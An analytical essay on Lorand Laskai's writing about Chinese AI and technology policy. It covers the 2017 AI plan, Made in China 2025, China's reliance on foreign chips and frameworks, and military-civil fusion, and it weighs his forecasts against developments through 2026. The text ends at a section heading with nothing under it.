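# Lorand Laskai on Chinese AI and technology policy

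## Laskai, DigiChina and China's 2017 AI plan

Lorand Laskai is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy. Between 2017 and 2021 he wrote about the Chinese state's plans for artificial intelligence (AI), China's reliance on foreign software and chips, what Beijing calls military-civil fusion (its strategy of joining the civilian and defence economies), and the effort in Washington to separate the American technology sector from China's. His forecasts predate ChatGPT and the American chip controls of October 2022.

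Laskai graduated from Swarthmore College in 2013 with a degree in political science. He worked in Beijing as lead researcher at Danwei, the *Financial Times*'s research division there, and then as a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. By 2019, according to a biographical note from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, he was a visiting researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and about to enter Yale Law School. He later testified before the commission and co-edited a series of reports on US-China decoupling for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. His author page at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) lists two pieces on military-civil fusion with the analyst Elsa Kania and one on technology competition with Ashley Feng.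 CNAS and DigiChina both still describe him as a law student, which is almost certainly out of date because he was due to start in 2019.

DigiChina, a project that began at the think tank New America and is now at Stanford University, translates and analyses Chinese technology policy documents. Much of the foreign debate about Chinese AI policy is about what such documents say, and people who don't read Chinese have to rely on English translations. Other translators use the project too. In its translation *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, Georgetown's CSET referred readers to DigiChina for two earlier documents instead of translating them again.

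The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator who picks one determines whether a sentence seems to be about engineering or state power. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a set of AI principles uses "safe/secure", which is awkward but accurate. In his introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* on a 2025 message from Xi Jinping, the project's editor, Graham Webster, warned that some contributors used their own translations of key terms, and he marked the important differences in footnotes.

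Laskai did sign the translation of those 2019 principles. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, credits it to him and Webster. According to the introduction to New America's *Translation* (2019), the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up an expert committee that March under Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Two of its seven members came from companies, the retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition firm Megvii. The committee's eight principles range from "harmony and friendliness" to "agile governance", and they include people's right to know and choose how their personal data is used. MERICS, a German institute for the study of China, called them the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. The State Council had promised the first ethical norms for AI by 2020, and the principles met that deadline.

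### The plan of July 2017

That promise appeared in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on July 20, 2017. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) made the text available in English by August 1. Laskai was not one of the four translators, who were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Webster, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Kania.

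The plan has three steps, each with a target for the size of the "core" AI industry and a larger one for related industries.

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Intended standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB | in step with the most advanced countries |
| 2025 | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB | some technologies and applications lead the world |
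| 2030 | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB | the world's primary AI innovation centre |

Laskai put the industry's size in 2017 at about 10 billion RMB, or $1.5 billion. To meet the first target from that base, the industry had to more than double every year for three years. After that, growth of 20 to 22 per cent a year would be enough. Either the drafters expected extraordinary early growth or they counted many more companies as "core" than Laskai did.

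The plan said China was second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in voice and visual recognition. But it acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and trailed in high-end chips, key equipment, materials and software. China also had far too few leading researchers, according to the plan.

The plan includes both state mobilization and market leadership among its four basic principles, so calling it central planning is incomplete. One principle calls for using the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings. Another, headed "Market-Dominant", leaves the choice of technical routes to companies and makes the government responsible for planning, guidance, security, market regulation and ethics.

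### What Laskai saw in it

In August 2017, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, a post for a CFR blog, Laskai described the plan in his subtitle as "Old-School Central Planning with a Futuristic Twist". The twist was the society the plan described, with "smart courts" that handle a case from gathering evidence to trial, an "intelligent government" that forecasts what the public will demand, and AI in farming, factories and policing to help an ageing country with limited resources. Officials would use old methods to get there, building industrial parks for AI companies, pressing firms in every sector to raise their "smartness levels", and turning the education system towards AI. Laskai thought these duller measures would probably matter more than the smart courts.

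Laskai also wondered why Beijing had issued the plan at all. It contained few concrete steps, which was normal, since Beijing often issues such documents to tell lower-level officials what the leadership cares about. But those officials seemed to know already. Shanghai, Tianjin and several ministries had AI policies under the five-year plan then in force, scientists at the two national academies had begun AI "megaprojects", and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing heavily.

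Laskai gave two explanations for the plan. First, he thought the Ministry of Science and Technology was trying to regain influence over advanced technology from rival ministries and the academies, and a new office to implement the plan would let it do so. He expected this to do harm because it added a layer of bureaucracy and because senior ministry officials had a history of meddling in research funding for short-term political ends. Second, he thought the leadership wanted to shape how a young technology spread through society, and believed that central coordination would let China commit more resources and attempt bigger projects than any other government could.

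Laskai wrote that the more spectacular parts of the plan would probably fall away, but that it might still succeed because China was putting resources into a society-wide push. He borrowed a comparison from Andrew Ng, formerly Baidu's chief scientist, who had likened AI to electricity. Miles Brundage and Joanna Bryson had pointed out that electrification took decades and a great deal of public money, and that the United States did not complete it until 1950. Laskai argued that AI would need a similar push and that Beijing meant to be first to make one.

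The forecast rests on that comparison, which concerns the spread of an existing technology. A government can pay for power lines without having invented the dynamo. So the argument gives some reason to expect wide use of AI in China, but almost none to expect planning to fill the gaps in theory and chips that the drafters had listed. The comparison also fits poorly with the idea of a special Chinese advantage, because the United States spread electricity without Chinese-style central planning.

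In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) published their own reading alongside the translation, in three separately signed parts that do not quite agree. Creemers headed his part "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". The Apollo programme had one clear objective, whereas the AI plan looked to him like a child's list for Santa, with little idea of how to get the items beyond spending money and some phrases included only to soothe offended parts of the bureaucracy. In his account, the legacy of the planned economy was a habit of reasoning. Party theorists name one "dominant contradiction" of the age, at that time the gap between the nation's material needs and its productivity, and derive from it a cascade of smaller problems for officials to solve. Creemers still took the document seriously, because leaders had committed political capital to it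 and would commit money too. He warned foreigners against reading it as a bid for world domination, since its main concerns were domestic, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population.

Creemers and Laskai mostly agree. Both saw vague goals backed by real resources, but they meant different things by planning. Laskai meant the instruments, namely the parks and the directives to industry, while Creemers meant how officials arrive at goals.

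Triolo and Webster shared Laskai's view of the science ministry, which they called "waning", but disagreed with him about what would decide the outcome. They argued that private companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers, so China would probably be among the leaders in several applications by 2030, and the plan might not be the reason. This is a stronger objection to Laskai than any in Creemers's part, because if companies were already moving, as Laskai himself reported, their later success is weak evidence that the government's push worked. Kania, by contrast, found the research agenda extensive and detailed, and thought China might overtake the United States.

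### Made in China 2025

Seven months later Laskai wrote about Made in China 2025, a programme to upgrade the country's manufacturing that the State Council had approved in 2015. In March 2018 the Trump administration announced tariffs on $60 billion of Chinese goods, and the US Trade Representative published a report of nearly 200 pages on Chinese trade practices. In *Why Does Everyone Hate Made in China 2025?*, Laskai counted 116 references to the programme in the report, compared with 13 to China's Cybersecurity Law, an ongoing grievance of American multinationals.

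Laskai granted that countries ordinarily try to move into more advanced industries as wages rise, but he objected to the programme's aim of "self-sufficiency". The target was 70 per cent by 2025 for core components and basic materials in industries such as aerospace and telecommunications equipment. He thought this broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and could devastate exporters like South Korea and Germany. He also thought China wanted to replace the high-technology economies more than to join them. Semi-official documents contained more detailed quotas. The industry ministry denied that these were policy, while MERICS argued that officials used such documents to pass targets to companies without openly violating WTO rules.

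Laskai was as troubled by the means as by the aim. The means included foreign acquisitions, agreements that made foreign companies hand over technology in exchange for access to the Chinese market, and commercial cyber espionage. His main example was Aixtron, a German machine maker. In 2016 a Chinese company, San'an Optoelectronics, cancelled a critical order on doubtful grounds, and Aixtron's shares fell. Soon afterwards Fujian Grand Chip, purportedly a private company, bid for Aixtron. The two Chinese companies shared an investor, a national semiconductor fund controlled by Beijing. Officials blocked the sale at the last moment. Laskai called his evidence of state guidance circumstantial, which seems right, since the shared investor shows only how someone could have coordinated the two moves.

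He advised Washington to insist on reciprocity but drop the "wrecking-ball" of tariffs that also hit allies. He wanted tighter screening of Chinese investment, a case at the WTO, a return to the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, and more money for education, infrastructure and basic science. In the programme's final year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was still debating it at its *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), subtitled "Who Is Winning?"

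Together, the two posts suggest that "central planning" describes the manufacturing programme better than the AI plan. The manufacturing programme's quotas for domestic components govern what factory managers buy, but the AI plan's target for the size of the industry in 2030 doesn't require anyone to take a specific action.

### Chinese AI planning since 2017

Officials acted on the AI plan without waiting for detailed orders, as would be expected if it worked mainly as a signal. In its 2025 history of Chinese AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era". Provinces wrote their own strategies, built research parks and competed with subsidies, and the state steered its existing venture capital funds towards AI. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, but the plan can explain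 little of that rise because it came out in late July.

Then the leadership changed course. From 2020, regulators halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, replaced the science ministry as the main authority on AI and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The ministry's recovery of authority, which Laskai had described in 2017, therefore lasted about three years. Policy reversed direction again after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A draft regulation of April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee that all training data and outputs were true and accurate. Chinese scholars and companies objected, and in July the government issued a softer version, with the country's economic planning agency as second signatory.

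Carnegie attributes these swings to Chinese leaders' confidence, saying they loosen control when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. Four periods, one of them unfinished, are weak evidence for a general rule. Until 2025, technological confidence and economic growth also rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which drove policy. Still, the sequence is evidence against the idea that officials were carrying out a thirteen-year schedule. Leaders who felt bound by the 2017 growth targets would have had good reason to spare the companies most likely to meet them.

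China's AI goals barely changed after the 2017 plan. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, which CSET notes was its first on the subject since October 2018. In CSET's translation of the official summary, Xi calls for breakthroughs in basic theory, high-end chips and foundational software, much the same gaps that the State Council had listed in the plan. Provincial leaders then hurried to endorse priorities that Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* called "not-so-new". Carnegie describes "AI+", the current campaign to put AI into every industry, as more a rallying cry than a policy with assigned duties. Liaoning Province responded with its own target of an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

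DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) discussed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Triolo wrote that China's five-year plans had long been high-level guidance, with flexibility about how to reach the goals. Ben Murphy, a translator at CSET, found that the new plan was meant to give companies more power, including greater freedom to choose technical routes in state-funded projects. He also found that it had many aspirations but few specifics, the same complaint Laskai made in 2017.

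The central government is taking back control of computing power, though. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet targets from above, often without considering demand or the electricity supply. Under the new plan, the central government will coordinate where data centres are built and continue work on a national network that sends computing jobs to underused sites. Schaefer's explanation is that the state can do little more to speed up the engineering of advanced chips but can directly reduce waste in infrastructure. This is roughly the division of labour implied by Laskai's electricity comparison. But the waste came from the mechanism he had described, in which Beijing signals a priority and local officials compete to show that they are responding.

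## Whether China can build its own AI software and chips

In *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (DigiChina, 2019), Laskai and Helen Toner, now executive director of CSET, discussed the gaps in theory, chips and software that the drafters of the 2017 plan had listed. The paper first appeared in a special report in October 2019.

They asked whether China had an independent base in the technologies that other AI products depend on. This base consists of the software frameworks in which developers build neural networks, the chips that train them, and the research that produces new methods. Many Chinese companies plainly succeeded commercially with AI, but a company can sell facial recognition all over China while getting all three from abroad.

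China's ability to build its own AI software and chips worried people in China before it worried Americans. In December 2018, leading AI scientists met in Suzhou for an annual award ceremony, where Li Deyi, president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, remarked that everyone mainly wanted to talk about the country's shortcomings.

### The evidence in 2019

A deep learning framework lets developers build a neural network without writing out the mathematics themselves. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch dominated the field. Baidu's PaddlePaddle trailed both by a factor of 3 to 10 on various measures of activity on GitHub, the American code-sharing site. PaddlePaddle's official account was the only user to defend it in one Chinese online discussion comparing frameworks.

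Laskai and Toner called these indicators informal, and GitHub activity probably undercounts software used inside Chinese factories. Their better argument was that network effects make it harder each year for a latecomer to catch up, because researchers want to use the same framework as their collaborators and a framework with more users gets better maintenance. Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen was building its own code-hosting site in case the US government cut off access to GitHub, but an anonymous contributor to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) doubted, for the same reason, that it would achieve much.

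Chinese AI chips mostly did inference, which means running a finished neural network. Training, which sets the network's parameters from data, is harder and requires enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. For training, Chinese companies bought graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia. SenseTime's computing centre alone had 14,000 of them. The likely alternatives were also American, including Google's own AI chips and Intel's and Xilinx's field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture.

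Some of China's most admired chip start-ups also relied on American technology. DeePhi Tech built its deep learning processors entirely on Xilinx's FPGAs, and in 2018 Xilinx bought the company. Chinese internet users complained that Beijing should have stopped the sale, until several bloggers pointed out that DeePhi could not survive without Xilinx's platform. Horizon Robotics, often billed as the "Intel of China", built its main processor architecture on an Intel FPGA. These two cases are a little weaker as evidence of dependence than they seem, since chip designers everywhere test designs on FPGAs, which are programmable, before paying for custom chips. Stronger evidence is that most Chinese AI companies licensed their core components, and that some start-ups, according to industry insiders, had Western firms do the design work itself.

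China was no stronger in research. By one estimate, almost three quarters of the AI researchers trained in China ended up overseas. Chinese papers had less citation impact than American and European ones. Deep learning researchers could name one significant recent contribution from a lab in China, the 2015 paper on residual networks (a training technique now widely used), but most struggled to name a second. That lab belonged to Microsoft, and the paper's lead author had since moved to Facebook in California. Money alone doesn't build a leading lab, because strong researchers want to work with other strong researchers. Investors also largely ignored companies working on foundational components, preferring financial technology, services and surveillance, which paid off quickly.

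### Kai-Fu Lee's objection

Laskai and Toner acknowledged that none of this might matter. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and AI scientist, had argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AI had entered an "age of implementation". In his view, the breakthrough, deep learning, had already happened, and the remaining work was to apply it to one business after another, which Chinese companies did very well. If Lee was right, a country could lead in AI using foundational technology developed elsewhere.

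They replied that researchers had the basic ideas of deep learning by the 1980s but lacked the data and computing power to use them. The image recognition experiments that set off the boom in 2011 and 2012 were more than minor tweaks but less than major breakthroughs. Laskai and Toner expected more advances of that size and cited recent ones in image generation, complex strategy games and language, all from labs doing fundamental research.

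They were right about the course of the technology. Language generation, the last item on their list, led to ChatGPT three years later. But the reply doesn't fully answer Lee's argument, because continued advances only hurt a country that can't get access to them. MERICS's 2025 study *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* found that much of the basic work on large language models was in public papers and code. Many leading Chinese models, including those of Lee's own company, 01.AI, used the architecture of Meta's LLaMA. 01.AI later stopped training new models and turned to implementation, selling services based on the models of DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou.

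So a good deal of the case for an independent base rests on the risk of losing access.

### ZTE, Huawei and the American variable

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from its American suppliers. Laskai and Toner described this as an addition to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which certain exports need a licence. It was actually a denial order, a harsher penalty that banned the exports outright, and the US government lifted it within months. That autumn Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned senior legislators that the AI industry could face a similar cutoff. DeepTech, a popular account for AI industry news, called TensorFlow and other American open-source frameworks "traps".

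Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, compared lacking core technologies to building a roof on someone else's walls. In August Huawei announced its first AI training chip and a framework, MindSpore, and in September Alibaba's chip subsidiary released an AI processor for cloud computing.

Laskai and Toner concluded from these events that Chinese companies had lacked a commercial reason to develop home-grown technology. Beijing had promoted such "indigenous innovation" since at least its science plan for 2006 to 2020, but the country still had no credible competitor to Windows or to Intel's processors. A company that can buy the best foreign chip has little reason to pay for the development of a worse Chinese one, whatever the government wants, but a ban removes that option. They therefore suggested that the critical variable might lie in the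 United States, because closing off its AI ecosystem would give Chinese researchers a reason to build their own platforms whatever the cost.

This argument is about incentives and does little to show whether the researchers would succeed. The supporting evidence was also weaker than it looked. Designing an advanced chip usually takes well over a year, so neither Huawei's August chip nor Alibaba's September one can have been a response to a listing in May. MERICS dates Huawei's first AI chip to 2017, PaddlePaddle to 2016 and the state's main semiconductor fund to 2014. In October 2018, after ZTE had lost its suppliers but before Huawei had, Xi said at the Politburo's AI session that China must have core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", according to CNAS (2019).

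A more modest version of the claim is better supported. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), which maps the Chinese AI industry of 2017 and 2018, reports that all the main Chinese technology companies accelerated their existing plans for AI chips after the ZTE and Huawei cases.

### Frameworks

The claim about frameworks has held up best. MERICS searched Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, and found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for TensorFlow and PyTorch, even though Huawei had moved MindSpore's development to Gitee. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and writes extensions that let PyTorch run on its Ascend chips. PaddlePaddle, however, has done better than the 2019 evidence suggested and is fairly widely used in Chinese industry. The ChinAI contributor's doubts about code hosting also seem justified, since many Chinese developers still prefer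 GitHub even though the industry ministry has backed Gitee since 2020.

Yet this dependence has done less harm than DeepTech feared. PyTorch and TensorFlow are open source under very permissive licences, and MERICS thinks it unlikely that Washington could take them away. Laskai and Toner didn't discuss CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own chips, which tied Chinese developers to an American company more tightly than either framework did. Developers wrote most AI models for CUDA, so moving them to another chip is expensive. In 2025, users of CANN, Huawei's substitute, still had frequent random crashes, and a model that ran on one Ascend chip needed significant changes to run on a later one.

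Chinese companies have been addressing that problem more by adapting software than by replacing frameworks. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the system it uses to serve its models to users, in a version for both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend 950. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reported for the state-run *Global Times* that the system was already handling large-scale user traffic on Ascend. In the same newspaper, Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, noted that Huawei has also written a plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. This approach avoids the network effects because developers can keep their familiar tools and change only the chip.

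### Training chips

Chinese chips now do inference on a larger scale than any example available in 2019. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, used Chinese chips to handle every request during the public test of a new model, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* that when SenseTime released a model in November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. But Laskai and Toner had already granted that Chinese chips could do inference, and their claim was about training.

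In 2025, MERICS judged Huawei's chips especially unsuitable for large training runs. DeepSeek had found even the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, inadequate for such runs. DeepSeek said it trained R1, the model that made it famous, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

The claim began to weaken in 2026. In June a team that included Huawei completed post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Feng 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and do particular tasks after it has learned from its data in pre-training, so this did not test the chips on the earlier stage. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, listed five models trained on Chinese chips and found that a growing number of labs were trying to move earlier phases of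 training onto them. In November China Telecom went further and trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips without any Nvidia GPUs. Its researchers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the chip (Radar Digital 2026, *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips*).

China Telecom is a state-owned company with a political interest in showing that Chinese hardware works. It would be stronger evidence if a top private lab pre-trained its best model on Chinese chips. In September 2026, analysts still said that training Chinese models often relied on American chips, according to *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Chinese chips are no longer used only for inference, but the reliance on foreign chips for training has not ended.

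Sales have shifted towards Chinese chips more than training practice has. In 2024 Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20 chips in China, while Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34 per cent of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to the research firm IDC (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of these chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier (China Money Network, *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls*, 2026). If IDC's percentages count units, Huawei shipped roughly 560,000 in the same six months.

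Laskai and Toner wrote about who designs chips but said little about who makes them. TSMC in Taiwan made Huawei's early AI chips, but the Entity listing and a later rule on foreign-made products barred Huawei from using TSMC's factories. Huawei then redesigned its chip for SMIC, the only Chinese company able to make advanced chips at the 7-nanometre level. The new version, the 910B, performed better than the old one but had fewer cores on a larger piece of silicon, which MERICS reads as a sign of production limits. The 910C is two 910Bs in one package. Every Chinese designer competes for SMIC's capacity, and Huawei has access to as much as 70 per cent of it. They also compete for high-bandwidth memory, which was not yet available from any Chinese maker in 2025.

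Those shortages persist. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei is releasing the training version of its Ascend 960 nine months early but admits that supply cannot keep up with demand. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the model developer MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100, citing limited computing power as the main reason, according to Chi and Xu.

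### Talent and original research

More of China's researchers now have reason to stay. MERICS cites data from the research group MacroPolo showing that a quarter of the world's elite AI scientists in 2022 had taken their first degrees at Chinese universities, and that the share of top researchers working in China had risen from 11 to 28 per cent in three years. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2019 estimate, which measures something different, but they suggest a weaker brain drain. DeepSeek's staff are young and mostly educated in China. The outflow hasn't stopped, though. In November 2025 Toner contributed to a *New York Times* article on how Chinese-born researchers remained critical to American AI (summarized in CSET 2025).

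The American chip controls cannot have caused the rise, because nearly all of it came before October 2022. Immigration barriers and political tension in the United States may have contributed. The growth of Chinese companies that could offer interesting work surely did too, reversing the chicken-and-egg problem of 2019.

The article's claim about original research has held up least well, and it may have been weak from the start. MERICS cites CSET data in which China passed the United States in its share of highly cited AI papers in 2016 and produced about 40 per cent of them in 2021. Laskai and Toner used citation impact, which adjusts for the number of papers, so a country that publishes a great deal can trail on it while leading in its share of highly cited papers. Their choice of measure hid how much good work China was already producing.

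DeepSeek is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a second Chinese contribution is hard to name. Its engineers combined existing techniques in ways that sharply cut the computing needed to train and run a leading model. They then published papers and the model's weights, the learned parameters that let others run and adapt it. This fits Laskai and Toner's description of AI as advancing through work that is neither a major breakthrough nor a minor tweak. They were right that this kind of research would matter, but too pessimistic about whether Chinese researchers would do it. In March 2025, five Chinese models were among the top twenty on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' blind votes, and DeepSeek's R1 was sixth.

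Some Chinese scholars still see the older pattern. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, whose views appear in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, thinks China remains relatively weak at going "from 0 to 1", meaning original breakthroughs, and excels at going "from 1 to 10". His view is similar to Lee's, but it doesn't account for work like DeepSeek's, which falls somewhere between the two.

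The 2019 complaint that investors ignored foundational work also no longer applies to China's model developers. In 2025 MERICS expected fewer companies to build large models and more to build applications. Baichuan had moved into medical AI, and the company behind Kimi was exploring more specialised uses. Yet Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that by June 2026 developers such as Zhipu and DeepSeek were developing trillion-parameter models with investors' support. Kimi's makers had also kept developing models, including a version called K2.7 Code.

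### Whether American restrictions were the cause

Washington never cut off China's access to AI frameworks, and Chinese alternatives never took over. As it tightened restrictions on chips, however, Huawei grew from a small seller to nearly level with Nvidia in China. Laskai and Toner's conclusion predicts this pattern, but Beijing also gave chips its heaviest support. Its semiconductor fund, set up in 2014, has had three phases, of 139, 204 and 340 billion yuan, and the first began four years before ZTE lost its suppliers. Either the money or the bans could account for much of the growth.

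Language models fit the theory poorly. Chinese developers made their fastest progress there while they still had a great deal of American technology, in the form of published research, open models and Nvidia chips that they had stockpiled, rented remotely or in some cases bought from smugglers. Beijing's own ban on foreign chatbots also protected them from competition at home. Scarcity did affect how they worked. MiniMax's engineers redesigned M4 from the architecture down because they were short of computing power, and Yan says this made the system 55 times more efficient in two months. But that shortage led engineers to use computing power more efficiently, whereas the theory is that a ban makes a company build its own platform.

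American restrictions were not all that kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a stronger chip than the H20, with a 25 per cent tariff. Sales did not recover because by then Beijing favoured local chips, according to another Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In August 2026 the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. Each company had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

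This counts against part of Laskai and Toner's 2019 argument, which was that the ZTE case had aligned industry with the government, so companies would want home-grown technology for their own reasons. In 2026, two of China's largest technology companies still wanted Nvidia's chips enough to go through a licensing process, and their own government was rationing the chips. Whether Chinese companies used American chips therefore depended at least partly on Beijing. American policy probably contributed to this, since MERICS describes the leadership's insistence on AI sovereignty as fairly recent and notes that earlier official documents still called for international cooperation. If so, lifting the restrictions doesn't undo their effect. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, a day after new American export rules came out, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia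 halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

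## Military-civil fusion and what it requires of Chinese companies

American officials cited military-civil fusion to defend many of their measures against Chinese technology companies, including the ban on Huawei equipment in US networks. Under this strategy, China wants its civilian and defence economies to share talent, resources and technology, from AI research to logistics. In January 2021, a week after Joe Biden took office, Elsa Kania and Laskai argued in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* that Washington was wrong to believe four things about the strategy: that Xi Jinping had invented it, that it gave China a decisive advantage, that Chinese law obliged companies to take part, and that nearly all of them already did.

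Laskai had described the problem behind the strategy in a CFR blog post of January 2018, *Civil-Military Fusion*. Eleven large state-owned conglomerates made most of China's weapons and had largely cut themselves off from everyone else, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had little contact with the private companies doing the most interesting work in AI. Many foreigners nonetheless assumed that technology passes easily from private firms to the army because the Chinese state is involved in so much of the economy.

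### An old aim and a narrow American definition

Chinese leaders have wanted to fix this since at least the early 1980s. Under Deng Xiaoping the phrase was *junmin jiehe*, "military-civil integration", and under Xi it became *junmin ronghe*, "military-civil fusion". Official English translations often use "civil-military integration" for both, so English readers can miss the change. The two differ partly in ambition and partly in timing. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* (April 2018), Laskai wrote that Beijing no longer wanted to wait for a technology to mature before bringing in the defence industry. The 2017 AI plan, for instance, made fusion one of its six main tasks.

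The earlier efforts mostly disappointed. In the 1990s and 2000s private firms lacked the capital for defence work, and senior officers kept buying from the state conglomerates, apparently out of habit and sometimes for bribes. Kania and Laskai concluded that Xi made fusion a national strategy because progress had stalled, and that the attention it received was therefore a sign of weakness. Attention alone is poor evidence of that, since leaders also talk a lot about things that are going well. Complaints from Chinese officials are better evidence. *In Drive for Tech Independence, Xi Doubles Down on Civil-Military Fusion*, which Laskai wrote for the Jamestown Foundation in May 2018, reports that the chief engineer of the defence industry regulator listed "four insufficients" in December 2017, including too little openness in the arms industry and too little sharing of military resources. Kania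 and Laskai also describe the idea that Xi invented fusion as a myth, but they don't name anyone who had said so outright.

Kania and Laskai's objection to the American definition of fusion matters more. In May 2020 President Trump suspended visas for certain Chinese students and researchers with ties to organisations that supported fusion. His proclamation defined fusion as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use. Kania and Laskai replied that this describes technology transfer in general. A Chinese company that sells the air force a drone of its own design is taking part in fusion as Beijing uses the word, but the proclamation's definition leaves it out. That definition does cover a state weapons institute that steals an American design, although nothing civilian is involved. Theft can contribute to fusion, but the remedies for theft are enforcement and better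 security, which would not stop the drone company's sales.

### The money, and Laskai's change of mind

Funding looked like the strongest evidence that military-civil fusion gave China an advantage. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 funds set up since 2015 to invest in companies related to fusion, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion. By contrast, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office for commercial technology, had a budget of $44 million in 2019.

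They warned against giving that comparison much weight. The Chinese figure covers several years, and officials often announce the amount they hope to raise, since most government funds must get about two thirds of their money from other sources. Some funds claimed more money than they had, others left money unspent, and some may have passed it back to the state-owned arms makers.

Laskai's table from May 2018 gives another reason for doubt. The top seven funds in it had stated capital of 362 billion yuan, including 200 billion in a single fund in Foshan, a city in Guangdong. On paper, Foshan's fund was larger than the first phase of the national semiconductor fund. If the 2021 total counts the Foshan fund at its announced size, that fund makes up about 45 per cent of the total.

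Kania and Laskai also pointed out that China was copying the United States, whose military and companies had together produced the integrated circuit, GPS and the internet. Chinese scholars use their own term for fusion to describe the American system. The PLA ran technology contests in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and opened a "rapid-response" office in the technology hub of Shenzhen. This copying shows that the Chinese thought the United States was ahead, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly they were catching up.

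Laskai had been more optimistic about fusion in 2018. In the April article he listed earlier failures but thought there were "reasons to believe this time is different". The PLA had opened more than 2,000 projects to private bidders and declassified over 3,000 defence patents, and the air force was testing supply drones with the retailer JD.com. More broadly, he argued that Xi had more power than any earlier leader to push reform through the defence industry, and that the big industrial plans all but guaranteed money for companies whose technology the PLA wanted.

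By 2021 he had given up the first reason and was doubtful about the second. He and Kania wrote that Xi appeared to have essentially abandoned reform of the large state enterprises, and that, apart from the campaign against military corruption, current policy had changed few of the conditions that defeated earlier attempts. Laskai described nearly the same obstacles as before but had lower expectations. He was also writing for a different audience. In 2018 few Americans had heard of fusion, and he was warning them not to dismiss it. By 2021 the secretary of state had given speeches about it. That probably explains some of the change in tone, though not the reversal on state enterprises.

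### What Chinese law can compel

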